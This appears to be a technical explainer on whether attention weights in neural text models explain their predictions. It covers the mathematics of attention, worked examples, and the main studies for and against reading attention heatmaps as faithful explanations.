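# Attention weights as explanations of text models

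## How attention weights control what each input contributes

Attention is a component of neural networks that combines many pieces of input in unequal proportions. In a text model, it computes a number called an attention weight for each input position (usually a word or a piece of a word). It multiplies the model's internal vector for each position by that position's weight, then adds the results. The weights are never negative and sum to one, so they resemble percentages. Since 2014, researchers have displayed them as heatmaps, with darker shading on the words with more weight, and many have offered these heatmaps as explanations of a model's output. The dispute over whether they explain it began with Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) and a reply, Wiegreffe and Pinter's *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). By 2022, the literature was large enough to warrant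 an introduction to the debate alone, *Is Attention Explanation?* by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues.

The network computes a new set of attention weights for each text, using a small sub-network whose parameters are learned in training. Newcomers can confuse attention weights with the network's parameters, which are also called weights, an older use of the word in the field. Training adjusts the parameters, which then stay the same for every input.

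### Attention on top of a recurrent encoder

Attention comes from machine translation. Translation networks of the early 2010s had an encoder, which turned the source sentence into a single fixed-length vector, and a decoder, which produced the translation from that vector. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that one vector was too small to hold a long sentence. They kept a vector for every source word and added attention, which let the decoder use a different mixture of those vectors for each word of the translation. On an English-to-French test, their model scored 26.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while a comparable model without attention scored 17.8. Other researchers soon added attention to models that classify texts, and the dispute about attention as explanation began with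 those models.

For example, a model that judges whether a film review is positive or negative first replaces each word with an embedding, a vector it stores for that word. A recurrent network then processes the embeddings in order, combining each word with the result from the previous position. A second recurrent network does the same from the last word to the first. Joining the two results for position i end to end gives the hidden state hᵢ, the model's vector for that position. The hidden state centres on its own word but also carries information from the rest of the text, which makes the heatmap harder to interpret word by word.

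Next, a scoring function turns each hidden state into a single number. Bahdanau and colleagues used additive scoring:

sᵢ = v · tanh(W₁hᵢ + W₂q)

The matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vector v are parameters, and tanh squeezes every component into the range from −1 to 1. The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies two vectors component by component and adds up the products. The vector q is the query, which represents whatever the text has to be relevant to. In translation, it is the decoder's state just before the next word. In a two-text task, where the model processes one text in light of another, it can be the vector for a question about a passage. Galassi, Lippi and Torroni (2020) point out in their survey, *Attention in Natural Language Processing*, that a single-text task such as sentiment classification usually has no query. The term W₂q then drops out, and the score depends only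 on the hidden state.

The other common choice is scaled dot-product scoring, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced:

sᵢ = (hᵢ · q) / √m

Here m is the number of components in each vector. The score is high when the hidden state and the query point in similar directions. The division keeps scores from growing with m. If the components are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance m, so without the division, vectors with 64 components typically produce scores with a magnitude of around 8. With scores that far apart, nearly all the weight would fall on one position, and training would get almost no signal about how to change the weights. The two scoring functions generally give similar results, though the dot product runs faster on modern hardware.

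The softmax function then converts the scores into weights:

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The exponential of any finite score is positive, so every position gets some weight. The division makes the weights sum to one, so one weight can rise only if others fall. The ratio between two weights depends only on the difference between their scores. A position whose score is one point higher than another's has about 2.7 times the weight, regardless of the other scores.

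The last step before the output is the weighted sum, which many authors call the context vector, and then the classifier itself:

c = Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ

ŷ = σ(θ · c)

The classifier's parameters are in the vector θ. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability, here the probability that the review is positive.

The training data for such a model are texts labeled with the right answers, but not with which words should get weight. Training adjusts the scoring function, the encoder and the classifier together to improve the model's answers. This works because every step above is smooth, meaning that a small change in a parameter produces a small change in the output. Some designs instead use "hard" attention, which picks a single position at random, with probability proportional to the weights, and passes on only that one. Hard attention needs other training methods, and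 nearly all the models in the dispute use the "soft" kind described above.

### The weight as a gate

A gate, in a neural network, is a computed number that multiplies a signal and so controls how much of it passes on. Yang and Wang (2020), in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, describe gating as control over the flow of information that need not distort its content. Attention weights fit the description, and a line of algebra shows how. The classifier takes the dot product of θ with a sum, and the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products:

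θ · c = Σᵢ αᵢ(θ · hᵢ)

The number θ · hᵢ is the evidence at position i. It is what the classifier would compute if that position's hidden state were its entire input, and its sign indicates whether the hidden state favours a positive or negative classification. Each position contributes its evidence times its attention weight to the output, so nearly all of the evidence reaches the output when the weight is near one, and almost none does when it is near zero.

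Gates were familiar to researchers before attention was. The LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997 that many text classifiers use as their encoder, has an input gate, a forget gate and an output gate, which control what enters, stays in and leaves the network's memory. Each gate holds a separate number between 0 and 1 for each component of a vector. An attention weight is coarser because it is a single number for the whole vector. Yang and Wang also point out that an LSTM's gates can all open or all close at once, whereas softmax makes attention weights add up to a fixed total.

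In some models, an attention weight acts as a gate. *An Introductory Survey on Attention Mechanisms in NLP Problems* (2018) describes a recurrent unit in which the attention weight αᵢ replaces one of the gates. The unit's new state is αᵢ times a proposed state plus (1 − αᵢ) times the old one, so a word with zero weight leaves the state unchanged. Gates have also been used as explanations themselves. In *Occam's Gates*, Raiman (2015) penalized the sum of the gate values during training, which pushed the network to open as few gates as possible, and then displayed the gates to show which inputs the network was using. For single-text tasks, *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) argues formally that attention reduces to a gating unit.

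### A worked example

Suppose the whole review is "film truly dreadful" and the scoring function gives the three positions scores of 0, 2 and 1. The exponentials of these scores are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which add to 11.11, and dividing each exponential by that total gives the weights. Suppose also that the evidence at the three positions is 0.1, −0.2 and −4.0. All the numbers are invented, but a trained model could produce them.

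| Word | Score | Weight | Evidence | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| truly | 2 | 0.67 | −0.2 | −0.13 |
| dreadful | 1 | 0.24 | −4.0 | −0.98 |

The contributions sum to −1.10, and σ(−1.10) is about 0.25, so the model gives the review a 25% chance of being positive and classifies it as negative. A heatmap of the weights would show "truly" darkest because it has two thirds of the total weight, but "dreadful" contributes nearly nine tenths of the output with about a quarter of the weight.

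This model is working normally. It gives "truly" a high weight, but the evidence at that position is weak, so the word contributes little. A contribution is the product of the weight and the evidence, and the heatmap shows only the weight. The weights would rank the contributions correctly if the evidence were of similar size everywhere, or if training gave the most weight to the positions with the strongest evidence. Neither condition follows from the equations, so experiments are needed to find out how far either holds in trained models.

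### Queries, keys, values, heads and layers

Vaswani and colleagues built the transformer, a translation model that uses attention and no recurrent network. Its design has since become standard in large language models. The transformer multiplies vectors by weights as earlier attention models do, but it does so far more often, and its vectors have more specialised roles.

In the recurrent classifier one hidden state does two things: it determines the score, and it is also the vector that the weight multiplies. A transformer splits these roles. From the vector at each position it computes a query, a key and a value, by multiplying the vector with three different parameter matrices. The match between one position's query and another position's key sets the weight, and the weight then multiplies the other position's value. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked as the rows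 of matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the number of components in a key and softmax works on each row separately. Yang and Wang compare this to a dictionary. An ordinary look-up finds the one key that equals the query and returns its value, while attention returns a blend of all the values, in proportion to how well their keys match. *Machine Learning* (2025) describes the keys as detectors for certain types of query, which route attention to the relevant value.

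Separate key and value vectors create another way for the gap in the film example to arise. A position's weight depends on its key, but the output receives its value vector, so a position can match the query perfectly and still contribute little because its value vector is close to zero. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) cites a 2020 result that the size of a position's contribution to the output is its weight times the length of its value vector.

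Each such computation, with its own parameter matrices, is an attention head, and a transformer runs many heads in parallel. The original model had eight in each attention layer, working with queries, keys and values of 64 components. It joined the eight outputs end to end and multiplied the result by another parameter matrix to produce an output of 512 components. It used several heads because a single weighted average blurs together information that separate heads can pick out from different places. The encoder stacked six such layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. Every position has its own query, so a head computes a full set of weights for each position rather than one set for the whole text. For a sentence of 20 words, the recurrent classifier produces 20 attention weights, while the original transformer's encoder produces 6 × 8 × 20 × 20, or 19,200. Anyone who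 draws a heatmap from a transformer has to choose a head and a layer, or a way of averaging over them.

Attention weights control only part of what flows through a transformer. A residual connection adds each attention layer's input to its output, so the vector at a position carries on to the next layer whatever weights the heads assign to it. Another sub-layer then processes each position separately, without attention. In models that generate text, a mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero. Without the mask, during training the model could copy the words it has to predict.

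Softmax also prevents a head from outputting nothing, because its weights sum to one even when no position holds anything useful. In 2023, Evan Miller proposed adding one to the denominator of the softmax so that the weights can sum to less than one. Another remedy is to add a gate, a separate number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's output after the weighted sum. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) examines models with such gates, and developers have since used gated attention in production models. In these models, the attention weight is one gate in a series, and a heatmap of the weights doesn't show the next gate.

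### Faithful and plausible explanations

Whether a heatmap explains an output depends on whether the explanation must be faithful, plausible, or both. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates these two criteria, which earlier work had often conflated. A faithful explanation accurately reflects how the model reached its output, while a plausible one convinces people. Neither property guarantees the other. For example, a program trained on human-written explanations will produce convincing text about a model's decisions, but nothing in that training makes the text match what the model did.

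Most readers of "film truly dreadful" would expect the heatmap to shade "dreadful" darkly. That would be plausible and, given the numbers above, also faithful if shading stands for a word's share in the output. Shading "truly" would be neither. A heatmap is troublesome when it shades the word everyone expects but the model's output came from somewhere else. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

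They also argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because that would require knowing how the model works, and anyone who knew that would not need the explanation. They treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so a critic can always find an input on which it fails. It is more useful to ask whether a method is faithful enough to rely on for a given model and task.

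*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) still uses both terms and adds a third, utility, which is whether an explanation helps someone reach a goal, such as making a more accurate decision. Utility is distinct from the other two. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn when to trust the model and do better as a result, even though the highlights have no connection to how the model works.

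### Measures of importance and distance

There is no direct record of a model's reasoning to hold a heatmap against, so researchers compare it with other measures of how much each word matters. Several of the experiments need a way to express how far apart two predictions are. The usual choice is total variation distance. For predictions p and r, each of which assigns a probability to every possible answer k, it is

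TVD(p, r) = ½ Σₖ |p(k) − r(k)|

The distance runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no answer in common. With only two answers, it is the change in the probability of either one, so a move from 25% positive to 46% positive is a distance of 0.21.

Leave-one-out importance is the total variation distance between the model's prediction on the full text and its prediction with one word removed. Gradient importance is the size of the derivative of the output with respect to one input, which measures how strongly the output responds to a very small change in that input. Changing a word can affect the output through both the attention weights and the vectors they multiply. Jain and Wallace held the weights constant when computing gradients, so their gradients measure only the effect through the vectors.

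The film example can illustrate both measures with two simplifications. The gradient is taken with respect to the evidence at each position, and removing a word leaves the scores and evidence of the other two words unchanged. Neither would hold exactly for a real recurrent encoder.

| Word | Weight | Contribution | Gradient importance | Leave-one-out importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
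| truly | 0.67 | −0.13 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| dreadful | 0.24 | −0.98 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

The gradient ranks "truly" first, by the same margin as the attention weights do. With the weights held constant, a small change in a word's evidence reaches the output multiplied by that word's attention weight, so the gradient here is the weight times a constant. It doesn't measure how much evidence the word contributes to the output.

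Leave-one-out importance ranks "dreadful" just ahead of "truly". Removing "dreadful" raises the probability of a positive review from 0.25 to 0.46. Removing "truly" lowers it from 0.25 to 0.05, although "truly" contributed almost nothing itself, because the softmax redistributes its weight among the remaining words and the weight on "dreadful" rises from 0.24 to 0.73. A word can therefore matter because it holds weight that would otherwise go to other words. Total variation distance ignores the direction of the change, so it does not distinguish this effect from evidence from the word itself.

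Neither measure is the ground truth about a model, and Jain and Wallace say explicitly that they do not treat theirs as such. Sun also notes that removing words may produce text unlike anything in the training data, so the model's response may reveal little about how it handles ordinary text.

Comparing two sets of attention weights takes a different measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It builds on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(a‖b) = Σᵢ aᵢ ln(aᵢ / bᵢ), which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as b gives little weight to positions where a gives much. The Jensen-Shannon version compares each distribution with the average of the two, m = (a + b) / 2:

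JSD(a, b) = ½ KL(a‖m) + ½ KL(b‖m)

Unlike the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same whichever distribution comes first. Its maximum is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, however long the text, and it reaches this when the two distributions put all their weight on entirely different positions. Swapping the weights of "truly" and "dreadful" in the film example gives a divergence of about 0.10 from the original weights and changes the prediction by a total variation distance of 0.19.

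## The case for reading attention weights as explanations

Researchers began to read attention weights as explanations in machine translation, five years before Jain and Wallace challenged the practice. It spread because people saw attention, as Bibal and colleagues recall, as a way to improve performance that also provided some explanation.

### Alignments between source and target words

An alignment records which source word or words each word of a translation comes from. Older statistical systems treated the alignment as an unobserved variable. The attention model computes it directly, as a row of weights for each translated word. Bahdanau and colleagues interpreted each weight as the probability that the new word translates a given source word, and wrote that the weight reflects how important that source position is in generating the new word.

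"Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate" shows the weights for four English sentences and their French translations as grids of grey squares. Most of the weight lay along the diagonal, since the two languages mostly share a word order. Where the order differs, the weights still matched words with the same meaning. "European Economic Area" became "zone économique européenne", and the weight for "zone" fell on "Area", the weight for "économique" on "Economic", and the weight for "européenne" on "European". In another sentence, "the man" became "l'homme". The right French article depends on the noun, and the weights for "l'" covered both "the" and "man", which a strict one-to-one alignment would not have allowed.

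Attention heatmaps are probably easiest to trust in translation, because anyone who knows both languages can check them. Still, the evidence in 2014 was four sentences judged by eye, three of them drawn at random from test sentences of 10 to 20 words. A 2015 follow-up, *Agreement-based Joint Training for Bidirectional Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, gave somewhat firmer support. Researchers trained one model for each direction of translation and encouraged the two to agree on their alignments, which improved both the alignments and the translations. That suggests the weights matter to the output, though joint training may have improved the alignments and the translations separately.

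### Entailment and document classification

Rocktäschel, Grefenstette and colleagues (2015), in *Reasoning about Entailment with Neural Attention*, applied the idea to pairs of English sentences. Their model had to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or is unrelated to it. For each word of the second sentence, it computed a new set of weights over the first. This raised accuracy from 80.9% to 83.5%, and the heatmaps seemed to show the model reasoning. They linked "trashcan" to "garbage can", and "kids" to "boy" and "girl". In a pair where the contradiction depended on the colour of a coat, the weight fell on "pink", which described the coat, and not on "yellow", which described a toy.

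Rocktäschel and colleagues hand-picked these examples from ten random samples per model, and they warned readers to take such interpretations "with care". Their classifier received both the attention-weighted sum and the last hidden state of the second sentence, so information could reach the output without being weighted by attention. When the two sentences were entirely unrelated, the attention weight shifted to function words such as articles, and the researchers suspected that the prediction then relied mostly on the last hidden state.

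Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016) made the claim more confidently in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*. Their model uses attention weights twice, first to combine the words of each sentence into a sentence vector and then to combine the sentence vectors into a document vector. They wrote that attention "provides insight into which words and sentences contribute to the classification decision", and called the visualization of these weights a "convenient side-effect" of a design meant to improve accuracy. On six datasets, the learned weights improved accuracy by 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points over a plain average.

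Yang and colleagues printed heatmaps of a few documents, and also plotted the weights on "good" and "bad" across a whole test set of restaurant and business reviews. The weights on "good" clustered near zero in one-star reviews and rose with the rating, while the weights on "bad" did the opposite. The researchers took this to mean that a word's importance to the model depends on context, since "good" in a one-star review may well belong to "not good". The plots are better evidence than a few selected documents, but they are still ambiguous. In "not good", a recurrent encoder can carry the negation into the hidden state for "good", which would then hold strong evidence for a low rating. A low weight there fits what people expect of the word "good", but it could still be a poor guide to where the evidence is.

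### Health records

Doctors can use a model that explains its predictions, and two of the best-known attention models of the period came from medicine. *RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) predicts heart failure from the diagnoses, medications and procedures recorded at a patient's past visits. A recurrent encoder's hidden states mix information from different visits, so RETAIN instead represents each visit as the sum of the embeddings of the codes recorded there. It uses recurrent networks only to compute the gates that scale these visit vectors. One network produces an attention weight αⱼ for each visit j. The other produces a vector βⱼ of numbers between −1 and 1, which scales each component of the visit's vector separately.

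With eₖ for the embedding of code k, θ for the classifier's parameters and ⊙ for multiplication component by component, the contribution of a code at visit j is

ωⱼₖ = αⱼ θ · (βⱼ ⊙ eₖ)

These contributions and a constant add up exactly to the score that the model turns into a probability. They correspond to the "contribution" column in the film example, not the "weight" column. Choi and colleagues clearly distinguished the two, explaining that readers can learn from αⱼ alone which visit was influential but not why.

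The design did not noticeably reduce accuracy. On AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who developed heart failure above one who did not, RETAIN scored 0.8705, an ordinary recurrent network 0.8706 and logistic regression 0.7900. The evidence for interpretability came from a single patient, who had skin problems for some time and then heart trouble. The recent heart codes contributed much more to the prediction than the skin codes, which contributed little. When the researchers reversed the order of the visits, the predicted risk fell from 24.7% to 9.0%.

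They also added two heart medications to the record, and the risk fell to 21.7%. The medications made negative contributions, but the contributions of heart valve disease and irregular heartbeat at the last visit also shrank. Those two codes had not changed, and eₖ and θ are the same for every patient, so the change must have come through αⱼ and βⱼ. A code can therefore affect the prediction by altering the gates on other codes, and its own contribution ωⱼₖ does not include that effect. Although the model was built for exact accounting, its contributions account for the prediction only when the gates are taken as given.

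### A physician's ratings of attention snippets

Hospitals label each stay with standard codes for diagnoses and procedures. In *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018) trained a model to assign these codes from discharge summaries averaging about 1,500 words. Nearly 9,000 codes occur in the data, and the evidence for each may be a short phrase anywhere in the summary, so the model computes a separate set of attention weights for every code. Each hidden state in its convolutional encoder covers only a short window of words. A high weight therefore points to a specific piece of text, which is not true of a recurrent encoder. Attention also improved accuracy. On average, 71% of the model's eight most confident codes were correct, against 58% for a convolutional network without attention.

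Mullenbach and colleagues noted that earlier papers with attention heatmaps had not asked people to evaluate them, and they ran such an evaluation with one physician. For each of 100 predicted codes, four methods each selected the four-word phrase they ranked as most important, and the physician saw each phrase in a snippet with five words of context on either side. The physician did not know which method had produced which snippet, and was asked to select every snippet that adequately explained the presence of the code and to mark any that were highly informative.

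| Method of selecting the snippet | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 46 | 22 |
| Word overlap with the code's official description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression coefficients | 41 | 18 |
| Convolutional network without attention | 36 | 13 |

Attention did well, but fewer than half of the snippets it selected were informative. With 100 codes, each count has a standard error of around four or five, so the order of the top three could easily be due to chance. The description method had an advantage because the researchers left out the roughly 12% of cases in which it found no overlap.

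That method uses no prediction model and only looks for words in the summary that resemble the code's description. Its snippets therefore cannot reflect how any model reached its output, yet the physician rated them about as highly as those from attention. The physician was asked whether a snippet explained the code, which it can do whether or not the model relied on it. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the ratings measure plausibility but not faithfulness. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021), which compares another method with a version of the attention model, says that the model's attention gives "some insight" into the decision, since the weights indicate which regions counted for more in the classification.

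### The weight is part of the computation

The main argument for all these readings is that an attention weight is one of the numbers the model used to reach its answer. Many other methods build an explanation afterwards. Mullenbach and colleagues cite one from 2016 that searches for a few features that closely approximate a single decision, but such an approximation may misrepresent the model. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) calls attention "naturally interpretable" because the weight has a clear meaning, which is how much a word counts in computing the next vector.

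The premise is true, so a heatmap accurately records one step in the computation. It also explains the decision only if the weights track the contributions, each hidden state mainly represents its own word, and every important route to the output passes through the weights. The first condition failed in the film example. RETAIN meets these conditions better than most models because Choi and colleagues designed it to and reported the whole product instead of the weight.

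In transformers, a large weight can have very little effect. Clark and colleagues studied BERT, a transformer that Google trained in 2018 to fill in missing words. In its sixth to tenth layers, more than half of all attention went to a marker that only separates one passage from the next. The gradients with respect to those weights were very small, so small changes to them would barely change the output. Clark and colleagues think an attention head puts its weight on the marker when its usual function doesn't apply.

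### The weights cost nothing extra

A model with attention already computes its weights for every prediction, so displaying them takes no further work. Leave-one-out importance for a discharge summary of 1,500 words would take 1,500 additional runs of the model. Gradients take less computation, but they need an extra backward pass for every code to be explained. Mullenbach and colleagues chose a simple attention design partly because it had to scale to thousands of codes.

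More broadly, Choi and colleagues describe a common belief that making a model interpretable means giving up accuracy, and RETAIN's results are evidence against it. RETAIN was slower to train, however, taking about 30 passes through the data compared with 10 for the ordinary recurrent network.

Attention weights are quick to compute, which is a good reason to look at them first, and perhaps to display them in a system that has no time for anything else. But this is no evidence that they are right, since the word-overlap method in the medical study was also quick to compute.

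### The patterns match what people know

The remaining argument is that attention weights often reproduce distinctions people already make, as they did with word alignment. Clark and colleagues tested this on grammar, using the 144 attention heads in BERT's base version. For each head, they treated the word with the most weight as a prediction of which word the current one depends on. They compared the best head for each grammatical relation with a baseline that always predicts the word at a fixed distance from the current one.

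| Relation | Best head (% correct) | Fixed distance (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Article or other determiner to its noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object to its verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Preposition to its object | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Noun to the noun it modifies | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations, using one head | 34.5 | 26.3 |

BERT had not been trained on labeled grammar. One head also did fairly well at coreference, the task of finding an earlier phrase that refers to the same thing. It was right 65% of the time, compared with 52% for choosing the nearest phrase with the same main word and 69% for a simple rule-based system. A small classifier trained on the weights of all heads together with word embeddings found the right grammatical parent for 77% of words. The figure was 30% with attention from a network whose parameters were mostly random, so the information came from BERT's training.

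Attention can also match grammar just because neighbouring words are often grammatically related. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, measured how much of the attention in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, connects grammatically related words. They excluded the 57% of attention that went to the first token of the sentence, which they considered uninformative. The share was highest in the middle layers, but the head with the highest share, 42%, put its weight on the previous word whatever the text was, and neighbouring words in their data are grammatically related 42% of the time. Other heads did respond to content. One linked an acronym to the phrase it stands for, and another linked a comma to the place name before it, which would help to predict the country or state that follows.

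Wu, Nguyen and Ong (2020), in *Structured Self-Attention Weights Encode Semantics in Sentiment Analysis*, tested whether attention weights reflect the sentiment of words. They started with one unit of attention at the output and divided it among the positions in each layer below according to the weights, which gave every input word a score. They then compared these scores with volunteers' ratings of how positive or negative nearly 14,000 words were. Strongly positive and strongly negative words both scored higher than neutral ones, in film reviews and in transcripts of people telling stories about their lives. Gradient scores did not show this pattern. Wu and colleagues suggest that attention may capture something gradients miss, but the comparison cannot show which of the two is closer to the model's reasoning, because it measures agreement with human opinions about words. They also averaged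 each word's score over all the texts in which it occurs, so the result describes a word's typical score and not its part in any one prediction.

If all these matches are genuine, they establish that attention weights encode linguistic structure. They do not establish that the weights explain a particular decision, since a model may contain information that it does not use for the text at hand. The two claims are closely related in translation, because an alignment describes the source of each translated word. They are much less closely related when the output is a sentiment label or a diagnosis.

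The wording of the claim shifted in the months after Jain and Wallace's paper. In April 2019, Vig wrote in *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* that attention can help interpret "a model's decisions". In June, Vig and Belinkov wrote that it can help interpret "the model", and they acknowledged the new doubts about using it to explain individual predictions. Clark and colleagues went further and said they aimed to find out what BERT had learned rather than to explain its predictions. They considered a head that tracks a grammatical relation an important finding "even if that head is not always used when making predictions".

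## The case that attention weights are not explanations

People who use a heatmap to explain a model's decision may be claiming that the darkest words mattered most to the output, that no other heatmap would explain the output equally well, or that an auditor can use heatmaps to check what a model relies on. In 2019, three research groups published experiments that count against these claims.

### Two requirements for an explanation

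Jain and Wallace questioned the common assumption that the words with high attention weights are responsible for the output. As far as they knew, nobody had formally tested it, and Wallace had co-written a 2016 paper that presented attention as a source of interpretability. They reasoned that if the weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should correlate with other measures of each word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction. If the prediction stays the same, a heatmap of the changed weights is as valid an explanation as the original heatmap.

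Their main models had the same design as the film-review classifier described earlier, with an LSTM as the recurrent encoder. For comparison, they trained models with an "averaging" encoder, which computes each hidden state from a single word, so the state carries no information from the rest of the text.

In seven of the tasks, the models classified a single text. They judged the sentiment of sentences and of longer IMDB film reviews, whether a tweet mentioned a harmful drug reaction, whether a post in the 20 Newsgroups collection was about hockey or baseball, and whether a news story was about business or world affairs. They also classified hospital discharge summaries by whether the patient had diabetes, and by whether a case of anemia was acute or chronic. In the two-text tasks, the models answered questions about CNN news articles and about short artificial stories, and judged whether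 one sentence implies another.

### Weights compared with gradients and word removal

To compare attention weights with gradient importance and leave-one-out importance, Jain and Wallace used Kendall's τ, which measures how far two rankings agree:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of word pairs that both measures rank in the same order, and D is the number they rank in opposite orders. τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings. In "film truly dreadful", the weights and leave-one-out importance rank two of the three pairs in the same order and rank "truly" and "dreadful" in opposite orders, so τ is 0.33.

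The table gives the average τ for six of the tasks. Where there are two figures, they are the lowest and highest averages among the classes the model can predict.

| Task | Gradient, recurrent encoder | Gradient, averaging encoder | Leave-one-out, recurrent encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
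| Anemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |
| CNN questions | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Sentence entailment | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

A τ of 0.37 means that the weights and gradients put just over two thirds of word pairs in the same order, when chance would give half. On 20 Newsgroups, the recurrent model's weights agreed with the gradients barely more often than chance. With the averaging encoder, more than 80% of pairs agreed on both datasets. Jain and Wallace attribute the difference to how the recurrent encoder mixes words.

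These results are evidence against the claim that attention weights identify the important words, at least in recurrent models, but the strength of that evidence depends on the measures used for comparison. In an averaging model, as in the film example, the gradient for a word contains that word's attention weight as a factor, so some of the high agreement in that column results from how the gradient is calculated. Leave-one-out importance doesn't have this problem, and its agreement with attention weights was still much higher in the averaging models than in the recurrent models, by about 0.375 on average.

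A broader objection is that a low correlation between attention and another importance measure counts against attention only if the other measure is close to the truth. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes a 2021 study by Neely and colleagues that raised this objection and found little correlation among a range of importance measures. In Jain and Wallace's experiments, however, gradients and leave-one-out importance correlated considerably better with each other than attention did with either, by more than 0.2 on average. The only exception was sentence entailment.

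Jain and Wallace also conceded that τ counts every pair of words, including the many pairs in which neither word matters. These pairs add noise, so τ may be low even if the weights agree with the other measures about the few most important words. Jain and Wallace argued, however, that the noise should have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out importance just as much. They admitted that how strong a correlation should be is subjective.

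### Shuffling the weights

The permutation test measures whether the prediction depends on which positions have the high weights. Jain and Wallace ran the encoder once on each text and kept its hidden states fixed. They then shuffled the attention weights among the positions 100 times, ran the classifier on each new weighted sum, and recorded the median change in the prediction.

They found many texts in which one word had a large weight, yet shuffling the weights barely changed the model's output. One was a negative film review in which "waste" stood out in the heatmap. The model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and the median shuffle changed that by 0.006.

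The gate equation shows when this can happen. If eᵢ is the evidence at position i and the shuffled weights are αᵢ′, the total evidence that reaches the output changes by

Σᵢ (αᵢ′ − αᵢ) eᵢ

The original and shuffled weights each sum to one, so if the evidence is the same at every position, shuffling does not change the output. A small change in output despite one very large weight therefore suggests that most hidden states hold similar evidence. In that case, the heatmap may highlight "waste" even though the model could have reached nearly the same answer from other positions.

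The change can also be small because the test measures probabilities. A probability of 0.01 corresponds to total evidence of about −4.6, which has to rise by 0.7 before the probability reaches 0.02. In "film truly dreadful", where the probability is 0.25, a rise of only 0.05 in the evidence raises the probability by the same 0.01. A confident prediction can therefore look insensitive to the weights even when the evidence behind it has changed quite a lot.

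If shuffling the attention weights barely changes the output, the model didn't need the most heavily weighted position to reach that output. But the heatmap can be wrong even when the change is large. For "film truly dreadful", the median change in output over all six arrangements of the weights is about 0.15, so the arrangement matters, yet the heatmap highlights the wrong word.

### Searching for a different heatmap

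Random shuffles don't show how different a heatmap could be while the prediction stays the same. To find out, Jain and Wallace searched for adversarial attention, meaning weights as far as possible from the learned ones that leave the output nearly unchanged. For each text, they looked for k sets of weights α⁽¹⁾ to α⁽ᵏ⁾ that maximize

Σᵢ JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α) + (1 / k(k − 1)) Σᵢ<ⱼ JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α⁽ʲ⁾)

subject to TVD(ŷ⁽ⁱ⁾, ŷ) ≤ ε for every i.

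Here α is the learned set of weights, ŷ is the original prediction and ŷ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the prediction with the i-th new set. The first sum rewards distance from the learned weights, and the second rewards variety among the new sets. The tolerance ε was 0.01 for text classification, so the probabilities could move by at most one percentage point. It was 0.05 for question answering, where small changes to many possible answers can add up. The researchers replaced the strict limit with a heavy penalty for exceeding it, so they could search by gradient descent. They reported the largest divergence among the sets that stayed within the tolerance.

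For many texts, that divergence was close to the maximum of 0.69, so the two heatmaps highlighted almost entirely different words. In the review with "waste", the search moved the weight to "was" and the prediction stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argued that the two words cannot both be responsible for the output. The search was only slightly harder when the model put most of its weight on one word.

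The same is possible in "film truly dreadful". The learned weights are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. Weights of 0.71, 0 and 0.29 give exactly the same output, and their divergence from the learned weights is about 0.37. "Film" now has the darkest shading, and "truly" has none. Neither word provides much evidence, so moving weight between them hardly affects the output, nearly all of which comes from "dreadful" in both cases.

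The search shows that a heatmap is not the only possible account of a prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 taxonomy of explanation methods, describes attention as ["not uniquely identified by the model's output"]. Some accounts can still be better than others. In the film example, both heatmaps are poor guides, while a list of contributions would name "dreadful" in either case.

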